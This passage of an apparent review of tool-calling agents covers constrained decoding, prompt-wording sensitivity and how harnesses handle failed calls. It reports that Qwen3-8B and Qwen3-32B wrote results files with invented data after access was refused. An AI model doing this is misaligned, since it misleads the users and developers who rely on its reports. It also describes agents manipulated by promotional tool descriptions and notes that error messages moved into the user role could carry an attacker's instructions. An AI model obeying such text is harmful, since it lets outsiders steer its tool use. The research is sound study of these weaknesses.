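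Some of the gains from masking are less impressive than they look. Masking raised Gemma2-9B's score on school arithmetic with JSON answers from 0% to 87%, but the unmasked score was zero because almost none of the replies passed the strict parser. A few lines of code to strip the code fences might have made many of them parse. When models reasoned freely before writing the JSON, enforcing the format alone added at most 1.2 points on four-name problems for nine of the ten models.

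Most of the remaining gain came from a second kind of constraint, which limits the answer itself. When a question had four names, Nguyen and colleagues' mask allowed only four-letter answers. This added as much as 17.4 points. In one case the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the mask requiring a fourth letter, it answered "oyaa". The prompts were the same with and without the mask, but the mask supplied the answer's length, which the model otherwise had to work out.

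Developers can use this for tool calls whenever the harness has information about the right arguments. Ana's harness could list the existing files and allow only those as values of `path`. The agent could then no longer request a missing file, although it could still request the wrong file.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about masks for small models. Ray gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 short problems each. With only an instruction in the prompt to use JSON, 61.5% of replies fit the schema and 19.7% contained the right answer. With a mask, all replies fit the schema, but only 11.0% contained the right answer.

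This loss matters only if the harness can extract answers from malformed replies. The two methods produced nearly equal shares of replies that were both right and valid, at 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. The mask's effect also varied by model, and SmolLM2, the largest of the three, became more accurate with it.

The kind of error changed much more, with valid but wrong replies rising from 49.5% to 88.9%. A malformed reply triggers an error message and perhaps a retry, whereas a valid but wrong reply goes straight to the tool. The mask could therefore harm an agent that can recover from errors, even if the number of correct first attempts stays the same.

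Ray's most striking result comes from a test of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 requests to schedule a meeting with a calendar tool. The model had to fill in the title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every reply fit the schema with or without a mask, but the share with the right arguments fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, only the duration was wrong. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid call for 180 minutes.

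The mask alone can't explain this, so something else must have differed between the two conditions. If all 200 replies were valid without the mask, a mask that blocks only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to block, and the replies should hardly have changed. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that, with an identical prompt and a grammar that allows every valid call, the mask can't lower the chance of a correct call. The same problem appears in another of Ray's tasks, tracking objects, where 98.7% of replies were valid without the mask, yet the share that were both right and valid fell from 29% to 16.5% with it.

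The prompt may have caused the difference. Ray prints one short prompt for the calendar task, which names the tool but not its arguments. A model could hardly have guessed names such as `duration_minutes` 200 times in a row, so the runs without a mask presumably included further instructions, and the masked runs may not have. Nguyen and colleagues show that a mismatch between prompt and mask can reduce accuracy. When they asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

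The engine's grammar may also have been narrower than the schema, for example by fixing the order of the arguments, or the software may have had a bug. Ray had to patch one of the two serving programs to make it run, and SmolLM2's accuracy differed between them. Since almost all the errors are in a single number, a local cause like this seems more likely to me than a general loss of reasoning ability. Comparing the two conditions token by token on a few requests would probably show which explanation is right.

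Whatever the cause, Ray's result is a good reason to check the contents of calls before and after switching on strict mode, because the share of valid calls was 100% both times.

The studies agree more on what to do. In a smaller test of four models with 100 problems each, Ray had the models solve each problem first and format the answer afterwards. With this method, 40.7% of answers were both correct and valid, compared with 26.8% for a schema with only an answer field and 36.5% for one that also had a reasoning field. Nguyen and colleagues also got the best results for most models when they let them reason freely and constrained only the answer.

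### Invented tools and forced choices

A mask can also restrict the tool's name to a fixed list, which rules out invented tools. Lee and colleagues tested this on RoTBench and on part of another benchmark, MetaTool. In that part of MetaTool, none of the available tools fits the request and the right answer is "None", so the list of permitted names included "None". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

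| Model | RoTBench, no mask | RoTBench, mask | MetaTool "None", no mask | MetaTool "None", mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.2 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.1 | 64.8 | 53.5 | 66.2 |

On RoTBench every model chose the right tool more often with the mask. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the removal of formatting errors, which must have been very common for Qwen2.5-3B. The gains for the two Llama models amount to only seven test cases each.

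The MetaTool results are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B lost almost 23 points, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the list led it to name a tool even when none was appropriate. That doesn't seem to be a general effect of such lists, because one other model stayed level and both Llama models improved considerably. The prompt also asked for a brief explanation of the choice, but the enforced format had room only for the tool's name. Qwen2.5-3B may have depended on writing that explanation more than the other models did. A fairer test would enforce a format that includes the explanation.

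A mask that permits only listed tool names could force a wrong choice, much as a mask turned 89000 into 890000. Suppose Ana's agent has two tools, `replace_text` and `edit_image`, and the model starts to call an invented tool, `edit_file`. The mask permits "edit" because `edit_image` starts that way, but after that `edit_image` is the only name the model can complete. Without the mask, the harness would have reported an unknown tool, and the model could have chosen again from the list.

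Renaming the tools addresses the cause more directly. Lee and colleagues suspected that models invent tools because they fall back on names that were common in their training data. Their method, PA-Tool, shows a model the description of a tool and has it propose a name 32 times. It then picks the proposal that is spelled almost the same as the most others. `DietTool`, for example, became `diet_insights`. The harness shows the model the new names and translates them back to the originals before it runs anything.

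For Llama3.1-8B, renaming worked better than the mask on RoTBench, raising correct choices from 58.1% to 68.6%. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 55.2% with renaming, far below its 78.1% with the mask, probably because new names don't fix formatting errors. With both methods together, Qwen2.5-3B recovered to 74.5% on the MetaTool requests that no tool fits, though it still did worse than with no mask.

On MetaTool's other tasks, renaming also removed 80% of the errors in which Llama3.1-8B invented a name. The effect was much smaller in τ-Bench, a simulated online shop where the agent serves a customer over a whole conversation. There, such errors fell from 115 to 98, and the share of completed tasks rose from 9.7% to 11.1%, so most of the failures must have had other causes.

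## Experiments on the wording of prompts and tool descriptions

PA-Tool renames tools to suit a model, which changes one small piece of an agent's input. Developers and users can reword four larger pieces, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

| What changes | Ana's version | Another version with the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Raise the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" | "The timeout is 30 seconds; make it 60" |
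| The system instructions, which the developer writes | "The project is in /home/ana/shop; change files there" | "Change files in the project, which is in /home/ana/shop" |
| The tool description | "Replace a piece of text in a file" | "Swap one string in a file for another" |
| The required output format | The call as a JSON object | The same call between named tags |

The first studies of prompt changes tested models on ordinary questions, without tools. In *Quantifying Language Models’ Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of models of the time could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats, though that was the extreme case.

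### Keeping the meaning fixed and ruling out luck

A sound experiment on wording changes a prompt's words without changing its meaning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) instead used system prompts that differed in meaning: one was neutral, one encouraged tool use and one stressed safety. GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool calls ranged from 16% to 73% across them. A model should respond to such differences, although a 57-point range means that safety depended heavily on the system prompt.

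Changing a prompt's wording can also change its meaning. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied agents with no assigned task and varied the sentence that told them so. "Do whatever you would like to do" and "There is currently no task for you to complete" describe the same situation, but only the first gives permission to act.

That study ran every wording ten times in each scenario, which helps rule out chance. In an education scenario, one Qwen model produced a statement that it needed an instruction in none of its ten runs with one wording and in all ten with another. If the wording made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 90,000 comparisons. A split of zero against five would occur about 3% of the time, so a few are likely to appear by chance in a study with dozens of comparisons.

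### Tools can make comparisons less stable

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, applied such controls to models with tools. They found that tools increased the effect of wording in many comparisons between models. They had predicted that tools would halve it, since a program returns the same answer however the user phrases the question.

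They gave six open models (8 to 30 billion parameters) questions from five domains, with each question worded five ways. A tool could compute the answer outright for questions about molecules and graphs (networks of points and links), but only for some questions about music scores. For financial tables and mathematics, the tools returned values that the model still had to combine. The models requested a tool by writing a line of plain text that began with "CALL".

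The measure is the spread of a pair of models, A and B, over the wordings w:

```text
D(w)   = accuracy of A with wording w − accuracy of B with wording w
spread = largest D(w) − smallest D(w)
```

If A beats B by 10 points with one wording and loses by 5 with another, the spread is 15 points.

All six models were more accurate on molecules, graphs and music with tools than when reasoning without them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 46% to 94% on molecules. All six did worse with tools on tables, and four did worse with them in mathematics. The table below shows how the spreads changed, counting each pair of models once for every notation, such as each of the four ways of writing a molecule.

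| Domain | Comparisons | Clearly wider with tools than with reasoning alone | Median change in spread | Share of variation that follows call frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 60 | 37 | +12 points | 94% |
| Graphs | 45 | 12 | +3 points | 75% |
| Music | 45 | 17 | +6 points | 57% |
| Tables | 45 | 15 | +8 points | 6% |
| Mathematics | 15 | 5 | +4 points | 7% |

The spread clearly narrowed in only two comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain the other results. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated one of the table tests with identical settings, 49% of the model's answers changed, but no spread changed by more than 3.6 points.

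### Why the wording mattered

For questions about molecules, the wording mostly affected whether a model called the tool. When asked how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule has, Qwen3-8B called the right tool and answered correctly with four of the five wordings. With the fifth, it counted the atoms in prose instead of calling a tool and got the answer wrong.

A model's accuracy therefore depends on how often it calls:

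```text
accuracy = accuracy without a call
           + call frequency × (accuracy with a call − accuracy without one)
```

Phi-4 called a tool in half of its runs on molecules and was right 75% of the time overall. When models called a tool, they were right at least 97% of the time. If Phi-4 was right in 98% of its runs with a call, it was right in about 52% of those without one, a gap of 46 percentage points. How often it called a tool varied by 27 points between wordings, enough to change its accuracy by about 12 points (0.27 × 0.46).

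Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's answer into the prompt, so that no model had to decide whether to call the tool. None of 150 comparisons then had a clearly wider spread than when the models answered without tools. In the second, they kept the tools but made half of the tools' answers about molecules wrong. The models called the tools as unevenly as before, but the extra spread disappeared because a call no longer helped much.

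Changes to the harness could also remove the problem on molecules. When three models made tool calls in plain text, 10 of 12 comparisons among them were wider than with direct answers. With native function calling, the same models called a tool every time and no comparison was wider. A second version of the tool description had the same effect in a slightly different group of three models, but a third version still left 9 of 12 comparisons wider. When the harness refused the first answer that came without a tool call, only one comparison was still wider.

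Native calling was less effective elsewhere. On graphs, it reduced the number of comparisons with a wider spread from four of nine to one. On tables, where the baseline was reasoning without tools, the number fell from six to four. All four remaining cases involved Mistral-Small-24B, which called a tool in 28% to 90% of its runs, depending on the wording. In mathematics, the spread was wider in two of three comparisons with native calling and in none with plain-text calls.

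Some of this sensitivity looks like a response to contradictory instructions. The tool description included instructions to write CALL lines and then a line with the answer, but the question came with a demand such as "Respond with only the option letter", which, taken literally, forbids a tool call. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model that the researchers tested separately, called a tool in at most 3% of runs with that wording and at least 61% with the others. When they replaced the various demands with one identical sentence, it called a tool every time. A developer could fix that problem by making the prompt consistent. But using the identical sentence helped Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 much less, and no single wording was the worst for every model.

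The wording matters more for ranking models than for choosing one to use. With tools, 4 of 15 pairs of models reversed order on molecules, with each model leading by more than 5 points under at least one wording. No pair did so without tools. Yet someone who chose the best model with one wording and then used it with the others would lose 3 points on average in music and less than 1 point elsewhere.

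It is unclear how far the result extends to new wordings. Using ten wordings instead of five nearly tripled the typical spread on molecule tasks with tools. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski accounted for chance in the choice of both wordings and questions, only 6 of the 37 molecule comparisons that had shown a wider spread still clearly did. They also left out tasks on which two of the models were nearly always right or wording made almost no difference (they exempted music from this rule), so their results can't establish how common the problem is.

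### Tool descriptions as advertising

A description can also influence which of several tools a model calls. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, 2025, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*) tested this on 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that each needed only one tool. For each request, they gave the model two copies of the tool and edited the description of one.

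Position alone had a large effect. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool for 80.2% of requests and the second for 13.6%. The researchers therefore ran every request with the tools in both orders. The next table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original for each model.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
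|---|---|---|
| "Most effective function", plus advice to call it "whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "Actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| An example of its use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Professional tone, same content | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Several edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The large effects came from edits that added new claims. Changing the tone, the closest of these edits to pure rewording, had little effect. Relying on a claim is not unreasonable when two tools are otherwise identical and the model has no other information, but nobody had checked whether the claims were true.

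This matters when tool providers compete, as they can under the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 that lets agents use tools from many outside providers. A provider can add one sentence to a tool's description, without improving the tool, and take users from a rival whose description is accurate. Across ten models, the copy with the assertive sentence was used correctly for 81.8% of requests and the original for 7.3%. If every provider added that sentence, the advantage would presumably cancel out and the descriptions would only be longer.

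Both copies in Faghih and colleagues' test did the same thing, so the test does not show how often users would end up with a worse tool. Real tools differ, and those differences may outweigh the advertising. *BiasBusters* (2025) compared equivalent tools from different providers and found that the choice depended most on how closely a tool's name, description and parameters matched the request. It also found that small edits to a description could shift choices significantly. Faghih and colleagues recommend giving agents an independent record of how each tool has performed, which a provider could not write for itself.

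### Changed wording and missing information

Many experiments on "perturbed" prompts remove facts or add false ones, which is a different problem. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how models fill in a tool's arguments. From records of an open model's runs, they derived five kinds of failure:

- **Missing information:** the call leaves out an argument that the task needs.
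- **Redundant information:** the call adds something the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results.
- **Hallucinated name:** the call uses an argument name that the tool does not have.
- **Task deviation:** a value differs from what the user wanted, such as the wrong region.
- **Specification mismatch:** a value has the wrong type or format, such as "Australia" where the tool needs an abbreviation.

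They then collected 600 runs for each of four models and changed the input in 15 ways, covering the tool documents, the user's request and the tool results. A run failed if its arguments no longer matched those of the original run. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's runs with each kind of failure, for eight of the changes.

| Change | Task deviation | Specification mismatch | Missing | Redundant | Hallucinated name |
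|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document: order of parameter descriptions changed | 19.0 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Document: descriptions of required parameters removed | 15.8 | 2.2 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Document: descriptions from unrelated tools | 26.0 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Document: wrong data types | 49.0 | 24.0 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Request: first parameter removed | 51.3 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
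| Request: parameters in complicated phrases | 28.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Result: field names in camel case (`fileName`) | 20.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Result: broken JSON | 13.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The experiment had no condition in which the input stayed the same, so these rates lack a baseline. Camel case should make little difference, yet 20% of the runs with it deviated from the task. Many of those runs would probably have deviated anyway, because a model can choose different arguments when it runs again on the same input. If the background rate is about 20%, removing a parameter from the request added roughly 30 percentage points, and changing the order of the descriptions caused no visible increase. The contrast was sharper for another model, ToolLLaMA-v2, which deviated in 0.7% of runs with camel case and 55% of runs with a missing parameter.

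The study mostly measures the harm from missing or false information. Wrong data types caused specification mismatches in 20% to 24% of runs for all four models. Hallucinated names stayed below 4% whatever the change, and Xiong and colleagues attribute them to the models themselves. Removing a detail did no harm when the request still implied it. For example, a request for "Japanese language (ja)" still worked without the code "ja".

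Other experiments have changed only the wording of the request. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor (2025) found that rephrasing requests reduced the number of calls that matched the reference answer, often because the argument values differed. But in a later simulated benchmark, cited by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, rephrased requests were among the changes that agents handled best. In *MemToC* (2026), removing a procedural statement that the tool could not be called again made Llama-3.1-8B follow correct tool results 9.3 points less often.

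### Output formats and strict scorers

Version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard tests sensitivity to format. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's package page, lists "Agentic Format Sensitivity" as the third part of that version, after web search and memory. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, describes all three as building blocks for agents.

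Testing different formats requires changes to the harness as well as the prompt. *Notation Matters* (2026) rewrote the tool schemas and calls from about 2,040 version 4 tasks in other notations, which required code to parse calls in each notation. In multi-turn tasks, the evaluator accepted only calls written in Python and would have failed a correct answer in any other notation, so the experiment could change only the notation of the input.

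Scorers can create the same problem on a smaller scale. In one JSON setup for version 2 of the leaderboard, *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) found that the scorer required the label "name" before the tool's name. It marked a call with the label "function" as wrong even if the tool and all the arguments were right. A reworded prompt that led the model to use the other label would appear to have made it worse at choosing tools. (In a real harness with an equally strict parser, of course, the call would fail too.)

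Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the scoring method can matter. Many multiple-choice tests score a model by which option letter has the highest probability as the first token, ignoring its written answer. When the researchers instead read the letter after the word "ANSWER:", in tests without tools, the median spread on graphs fell from 25 points to 5.

### Possible explanations

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied how small models process prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. In Llama3.2-3B, the lists for two such prompts moved further apart through the layers, whereas the lists for images of the same object move closer together in an image classifier. When Liu and Chu forced the two lists to be identical at a chosen layer, the model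 became less sensitive to the wording. This supports their account that the separation contributes to the sensitivity, though the result is largely to be expected because the later layers start from the same numbers. They used models with up to 4 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the account may not apply to agents.

Vague prompts may also contribute to sensitivity to wording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that instructions with higher average scores also had more stable scores. The stable instructions tended to use specific terms and explicit directions, such as "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs". The pattern arises partly because scores close to the maximum of 100 have little room to vary. Some versions also added irrelevant or ambiguous text, so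 they changed more than the wording.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

The clearest evidence against strong prompt sensitivity comes from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*. They had six recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, choose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later. They calculated the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices, then added a sentence with the user's name and tried 36 names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the interest rate, while the name explained a statistically insignificant 0.31%.

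An average over models could hide a name that raises one model's rate and lowers another's, but such effects and chance together accounted for only about 1.8% of the variance. The result is good evidence that these models are mostly unaffected by one kind of irrelevant detail. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the question involved no tools and its wording never changed. The share of variance also depends on how much the models differ, and in the main experiment their interest rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.3%.

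Evidence from programming agents supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on 500 tasks. Agents that used the same model in different frameworks had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for agents that used different models in the same framework. The framework's system prompt also had less influence on more capable models. A programming agent can hardly finish its task without tools, so the choice of whether to call one may be clearer.

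When a tool call is optional, model size alone does not predict sensitivity to wording. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, the wording affected how often the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters called tools, while those with at least 14 billion called them almost every time. But Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation, was the most sensitive of all. Better training may therefore matter more than size, although one model is weak evidence for that.

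Promotional wording in a tool's description can still influence a model that reasons well. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most affected of the ten models tested. It correctly used the tool with the assertive sentence for 87.2% of requests, and the identical tool with the original description for none.

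## Experiments on agents that repeat failed calls

When a tool call fails, the model's next prompt contains both the call and its error message. Ana's agent repeated the same call eight more times even though its prompt included the error "File not found".

A model that repeats a failed call may not have understood the error, or it may have copied the call from its prompt, since language models tend to reproduce text that appears there. The difference matters to developers because changing the history in the prompt is much easier than changing the model.

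### How a failed call affects the next one

Gumaan distinguished between the two explanations using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The test used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and a calendar. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each one in a fixed way, for example by dropping a required argument or making the tool's name plural, so that every model was given the same mistakes.

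A language model assigns a probability to any text, whether or not it would write that text itself. Gumaan calculated the probability of the failed call twice, first with the history up to that point and then with the failed call and its error message added. The corrective gain G compares the two:

```text
G = log p(failed call | history before it)
    − log p(failed call | history with the call and its error)
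```

A positive gain means the record of the failure made a repeat less likely. If the probability fell from 20% to 5%, G would be log 4, or about 1.4. If it rose from 1% to 10%, G would be −log 10, or about −2.3.

Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral message, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. Any change in probability must then come from the presence of the call itself. The further change from the neutral message to the real error shows what the error's meaning adds:

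```text
copying = log p(call | call + neutral message) − log p(call | history before it)
meaning = log p(call | call + error) − log p(call | call + neutral message)

−G = copying + meaning
```

Suppose the probability of repeating the call is 1% before the failure, 8% with the neutral message and 10% with the error. Copying is then the natural log of 8/1, or 2.1, and meaning is the natural log of 10/8, or 0.2. Because the meaning term is positive, the content of the error message did not discourage a repeat.

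The real results were similar. The gain was negative for all six models, and copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message also made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it names the tool and the faulty argument again. A second test gave three of the models short Python programs that had failed, along with the interpreter's error messages. In that test, the error message slightly lowered the probability of a repeat, but the effect of copying was typically about 61 times as large.

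Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. With a decoder that always takes the most probable token, the models would have repeated the failed call in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

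These figures show how strongly small models copy, but not how much copying contributes to ordinary loops. The average gain of −17.4 means that the call's probability typically rose by a factor of about 35 million, so the models would almost never have written these calls on their own. An agent in a loop usually repeats a call it generated itself, which was fairly probable from the start and has much less room to rise.

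### What reduced repetition in small models

A longer error message that named the right argument, a shorter one, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls all left the probability of a repeated call about the same. Quoting the failed call in the error message roughly doubled that probability, and a second identical failure raised it about 28-fold.

Removing the failed call's text worked much better. When the harness replaced the call with a generated description of the error, such as "an argument was badly formatted", 76% of the effect disappeared. Stating only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text rather than from describing the error.

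In the office test, the effect was weaker in larger SmolLM2 models, the only family tested at more than one size. The gain went from −23.9 at 135 million parameters to −13.9 at 1.7 billion. The larger models copied less but made no better use of the error message. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

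Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. The decoder always took the most probable token.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Runs that ended in a loop | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error | 10 | 7 | 31% |
| Kept them, with an instruction not to repeat | 14 | 4 | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 8 | 2 | 16% |
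| Deleted the failed attempt | 8 | 16 | 80% |
| Kept them, but blocked the exact call in the decoder | 10 | 3 | 8% |
| Used the description and the block | 8 | 1 | 7% |

Deletion was by far the worst because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake. The two methods that acted on the call's text reduced repetition but did not increase the number of tasks solved. In one run, the model got around the block by writing the same call with pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

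The model solved the most tasks when told not to repeat a failed call, although this instruction had no effect on the probability of a repeat in the earlier test. With 24 tasks and one model, the difference in repetition could easily be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that such an instruction is useless.

### When repeating a call is right

When a server is briefly unavailable, an agent should usually send the same request again. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and sorted errors by the correct response to each.

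| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The server is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | A required text is empty | Correct the argument and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The service refuses access | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the situation |

In their first study, models used tools to look up things such as flights and parcels in 60 invented scenarios, each with the first three kinds of error. The table below gives the percentage of next actions that were correct when the harness returned only the error, as most harnesses do.

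| Model | Temporary: repeated | Fixable: corrected | Unrecoverable: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 48 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 80 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 13 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 38 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (added later) | 42 | 33 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B (added later) | 32 | 23 | 100 |

Five of the six original models repeated the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. The models seem to have followed a default response more than they responded to the type of error. Qwen3-8B gave up after almost every error, which is right when access is denied. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called again, which is right after a temporary fault but produces a loop after a permanent one. It did use the error messages, since it corrected 98% of the fixable calls.

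### Where the harness puts the error

Woo and colleagues then varied how the harness delivered the same error. In some versions, the harness added a sentence of advice, for example that a retry should succeed. In others, it also added a note listing the failed call, its arguments and the error.

| Failed call and error | What the harness added |
|---|---|
| Kept | Nothing |
| Kept | Advice at the end of the error message |
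| Removed | Note and advice, normally at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Kept | Note and advice in a new user message |
| Removed | Note and advice in a new user message |

Moving the error into the user's message, even without advice, raised the rate of correct repeats after temporary faults to at least 92% in every model. But Qwen2.5-7B then stopped after 30% of unrecoverable errors instead of 100%, and Qwen3-8B after 60%. The change made these models more likely to repeat a call, but no better at telling temporary errors from unrecoverable ones.

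With advice added, every model chose correctly almost every time, except that Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after an unrecoverable error. Even adding "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the harness kept the failed call and put a new user message after it. The advice names the right action, so these scores partly measure whether models follow instructions, but the advice was the same wherever it appeared.

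A second study compared removing the failed call with keeping it and adding a new message. Keeping the call and adding a message was 3.9 percentage points better for the smaller models and 5.3 points better for the larger ones, but two Llama models accounted for almost all of the difference. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the harness added nothing, 2% when it removed the call, and 100% when it kept the call and added a message.

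Woo and colleagues also injected errors at 30 points in six real programming sessions. Keeping the call and adding a message produced the right action in 56% of cases with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 58% with Qwen3.6-27B, about 34 percentage points more than with the plain error. Removing the call produced the right action in 51% and 46% of cases, respectively. The difference between keeping and removing the call was statistically significant only for Qwen3.6-27B, and only when a response could count as correct even if it contained other calls.

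### ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet

In these two studies, the researchers knew what kind of error they had caused. They then built the method into their own inference engine (the program that runs the model), where it recognised errors by their wording. This version kept the failed call and added a user message.

ToolMaze is a benchmark whose tasks each contain one point where a tool can fail, temporarily or permanently. On tasks with a visible error, the method raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 or 70 billion. Most of the gain for the smaller models came from temporary failures, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%.

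ToolMaze's scoring suits the method unusually well because it rewards exactly the behaviour the method advises. After a temporary fault, a run can pass only if the agent calls the failed tool again. After a permanent fault, a run passes if the agent calls no other tool, even though the task remains unfinished. The advice could probably have helped more often, because the engine gave correct advice for only 30% of the visible errors and usually gave none. When a harness with perfect knowledge of each fault supplied the advice, the pass rate was another 17 to 19 points higher.

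Loud/Quiet has 24 longer tasks, which include both visible failures and tools that return corrupted data without an error. The score measures how closely the final state of the simulated system matches the correct one. On visible errors, the method lowered the score by 1.1 points for the smaller models and raised it by 0.5 for the larger ones, so there was no measurable benefit. One better decision after an error may not be enough to complete a long task.

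The result was more encouraging in a small test where a programming agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. In all 12 runs with the added message, the agent sent one request and reported the problem. Without the message, Qwen3-8B sent an average of 7.7 requests per run. It also wrote a results file with invented data in a third of those runs, and Qwen3-32B did so in half of its runs.

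Advice to retry can also cause damage. A payment may go through even though the confirmation times out, and a second call would then charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their first two studies, and they recommend advising a retry only where repeating the call is known to be safe.

### Keep, delete or rewrite

Developers have argued for all three ways of treating a failed call. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), based on work on the commercial agent Manus, recommends keeping failures in the history so that the model can use the evidence to avoid the same action. Adding to the history without editing it also lets the engine reuse earlier computation. Zhanfu Yang's restart model supports clearing the failed attempt instead. Gumaan recommends keeping the diagnosis but removing the call's text.

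Whether the record of a failed call makes a repeat more likely seems, at first sight, to depend on model size. Woo and colleagues calculated Gumaan's corrective gain for most of their larger models. It averaged +0.45 per token in the smaller group and +0.52 in the larger, compared with −1.03 in Gumaan's models. The record made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of cases.

But the two tests also used different calls. Gumaan's were mistakes that the models would hardly ever have made, while many of Woo and colleagues' were sensible requests that failed for outside reasons. If a call is already very probable, its probability can't rise much, so the change of sign may come partly from the choice of calls. Running the larger models on Gumaan's test cases would settle this.

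In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for keeping records of calls. They took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's work on CodeGym, a benchmark that requires many tool calls, and sampled the next action eight times with and without the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Most of these calls had succeeded, so the result is only indirect evidence about failed ones.

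In long tasks, harnesses often summarise old steps to save space. Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call and got an identical result in 29% of runs with the full history, compared with 57% of runs with summaries. Explicitly listing past actions in the summaries did not reliably help, with rates between 52% and 63%. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call even though its context still contained that call word for word.

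For models with several billion parameters, the evidence favours keeping the failed call and adding a new message, but for much smaller models it favours replacing the call with a description. There is little reason to delete a failed call without replacing it, especially when the decoder always picks the most probable token.

But the new message also moves text from a tool into the user's role. Models generally treat that role as more authoritative, so an attacker could use an error message to give the agent instructions.

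### Planning one call or the whole sequence

How an agent plans its calls can also affect how often it repeats them. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that chose one call at a time with agents that wrote the whole sequence first and revised it only when a call failed. Both answered questions using databases and Wikipedia, with the same tools and up to 30 calls. The table shows the percentage of questions on which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments.

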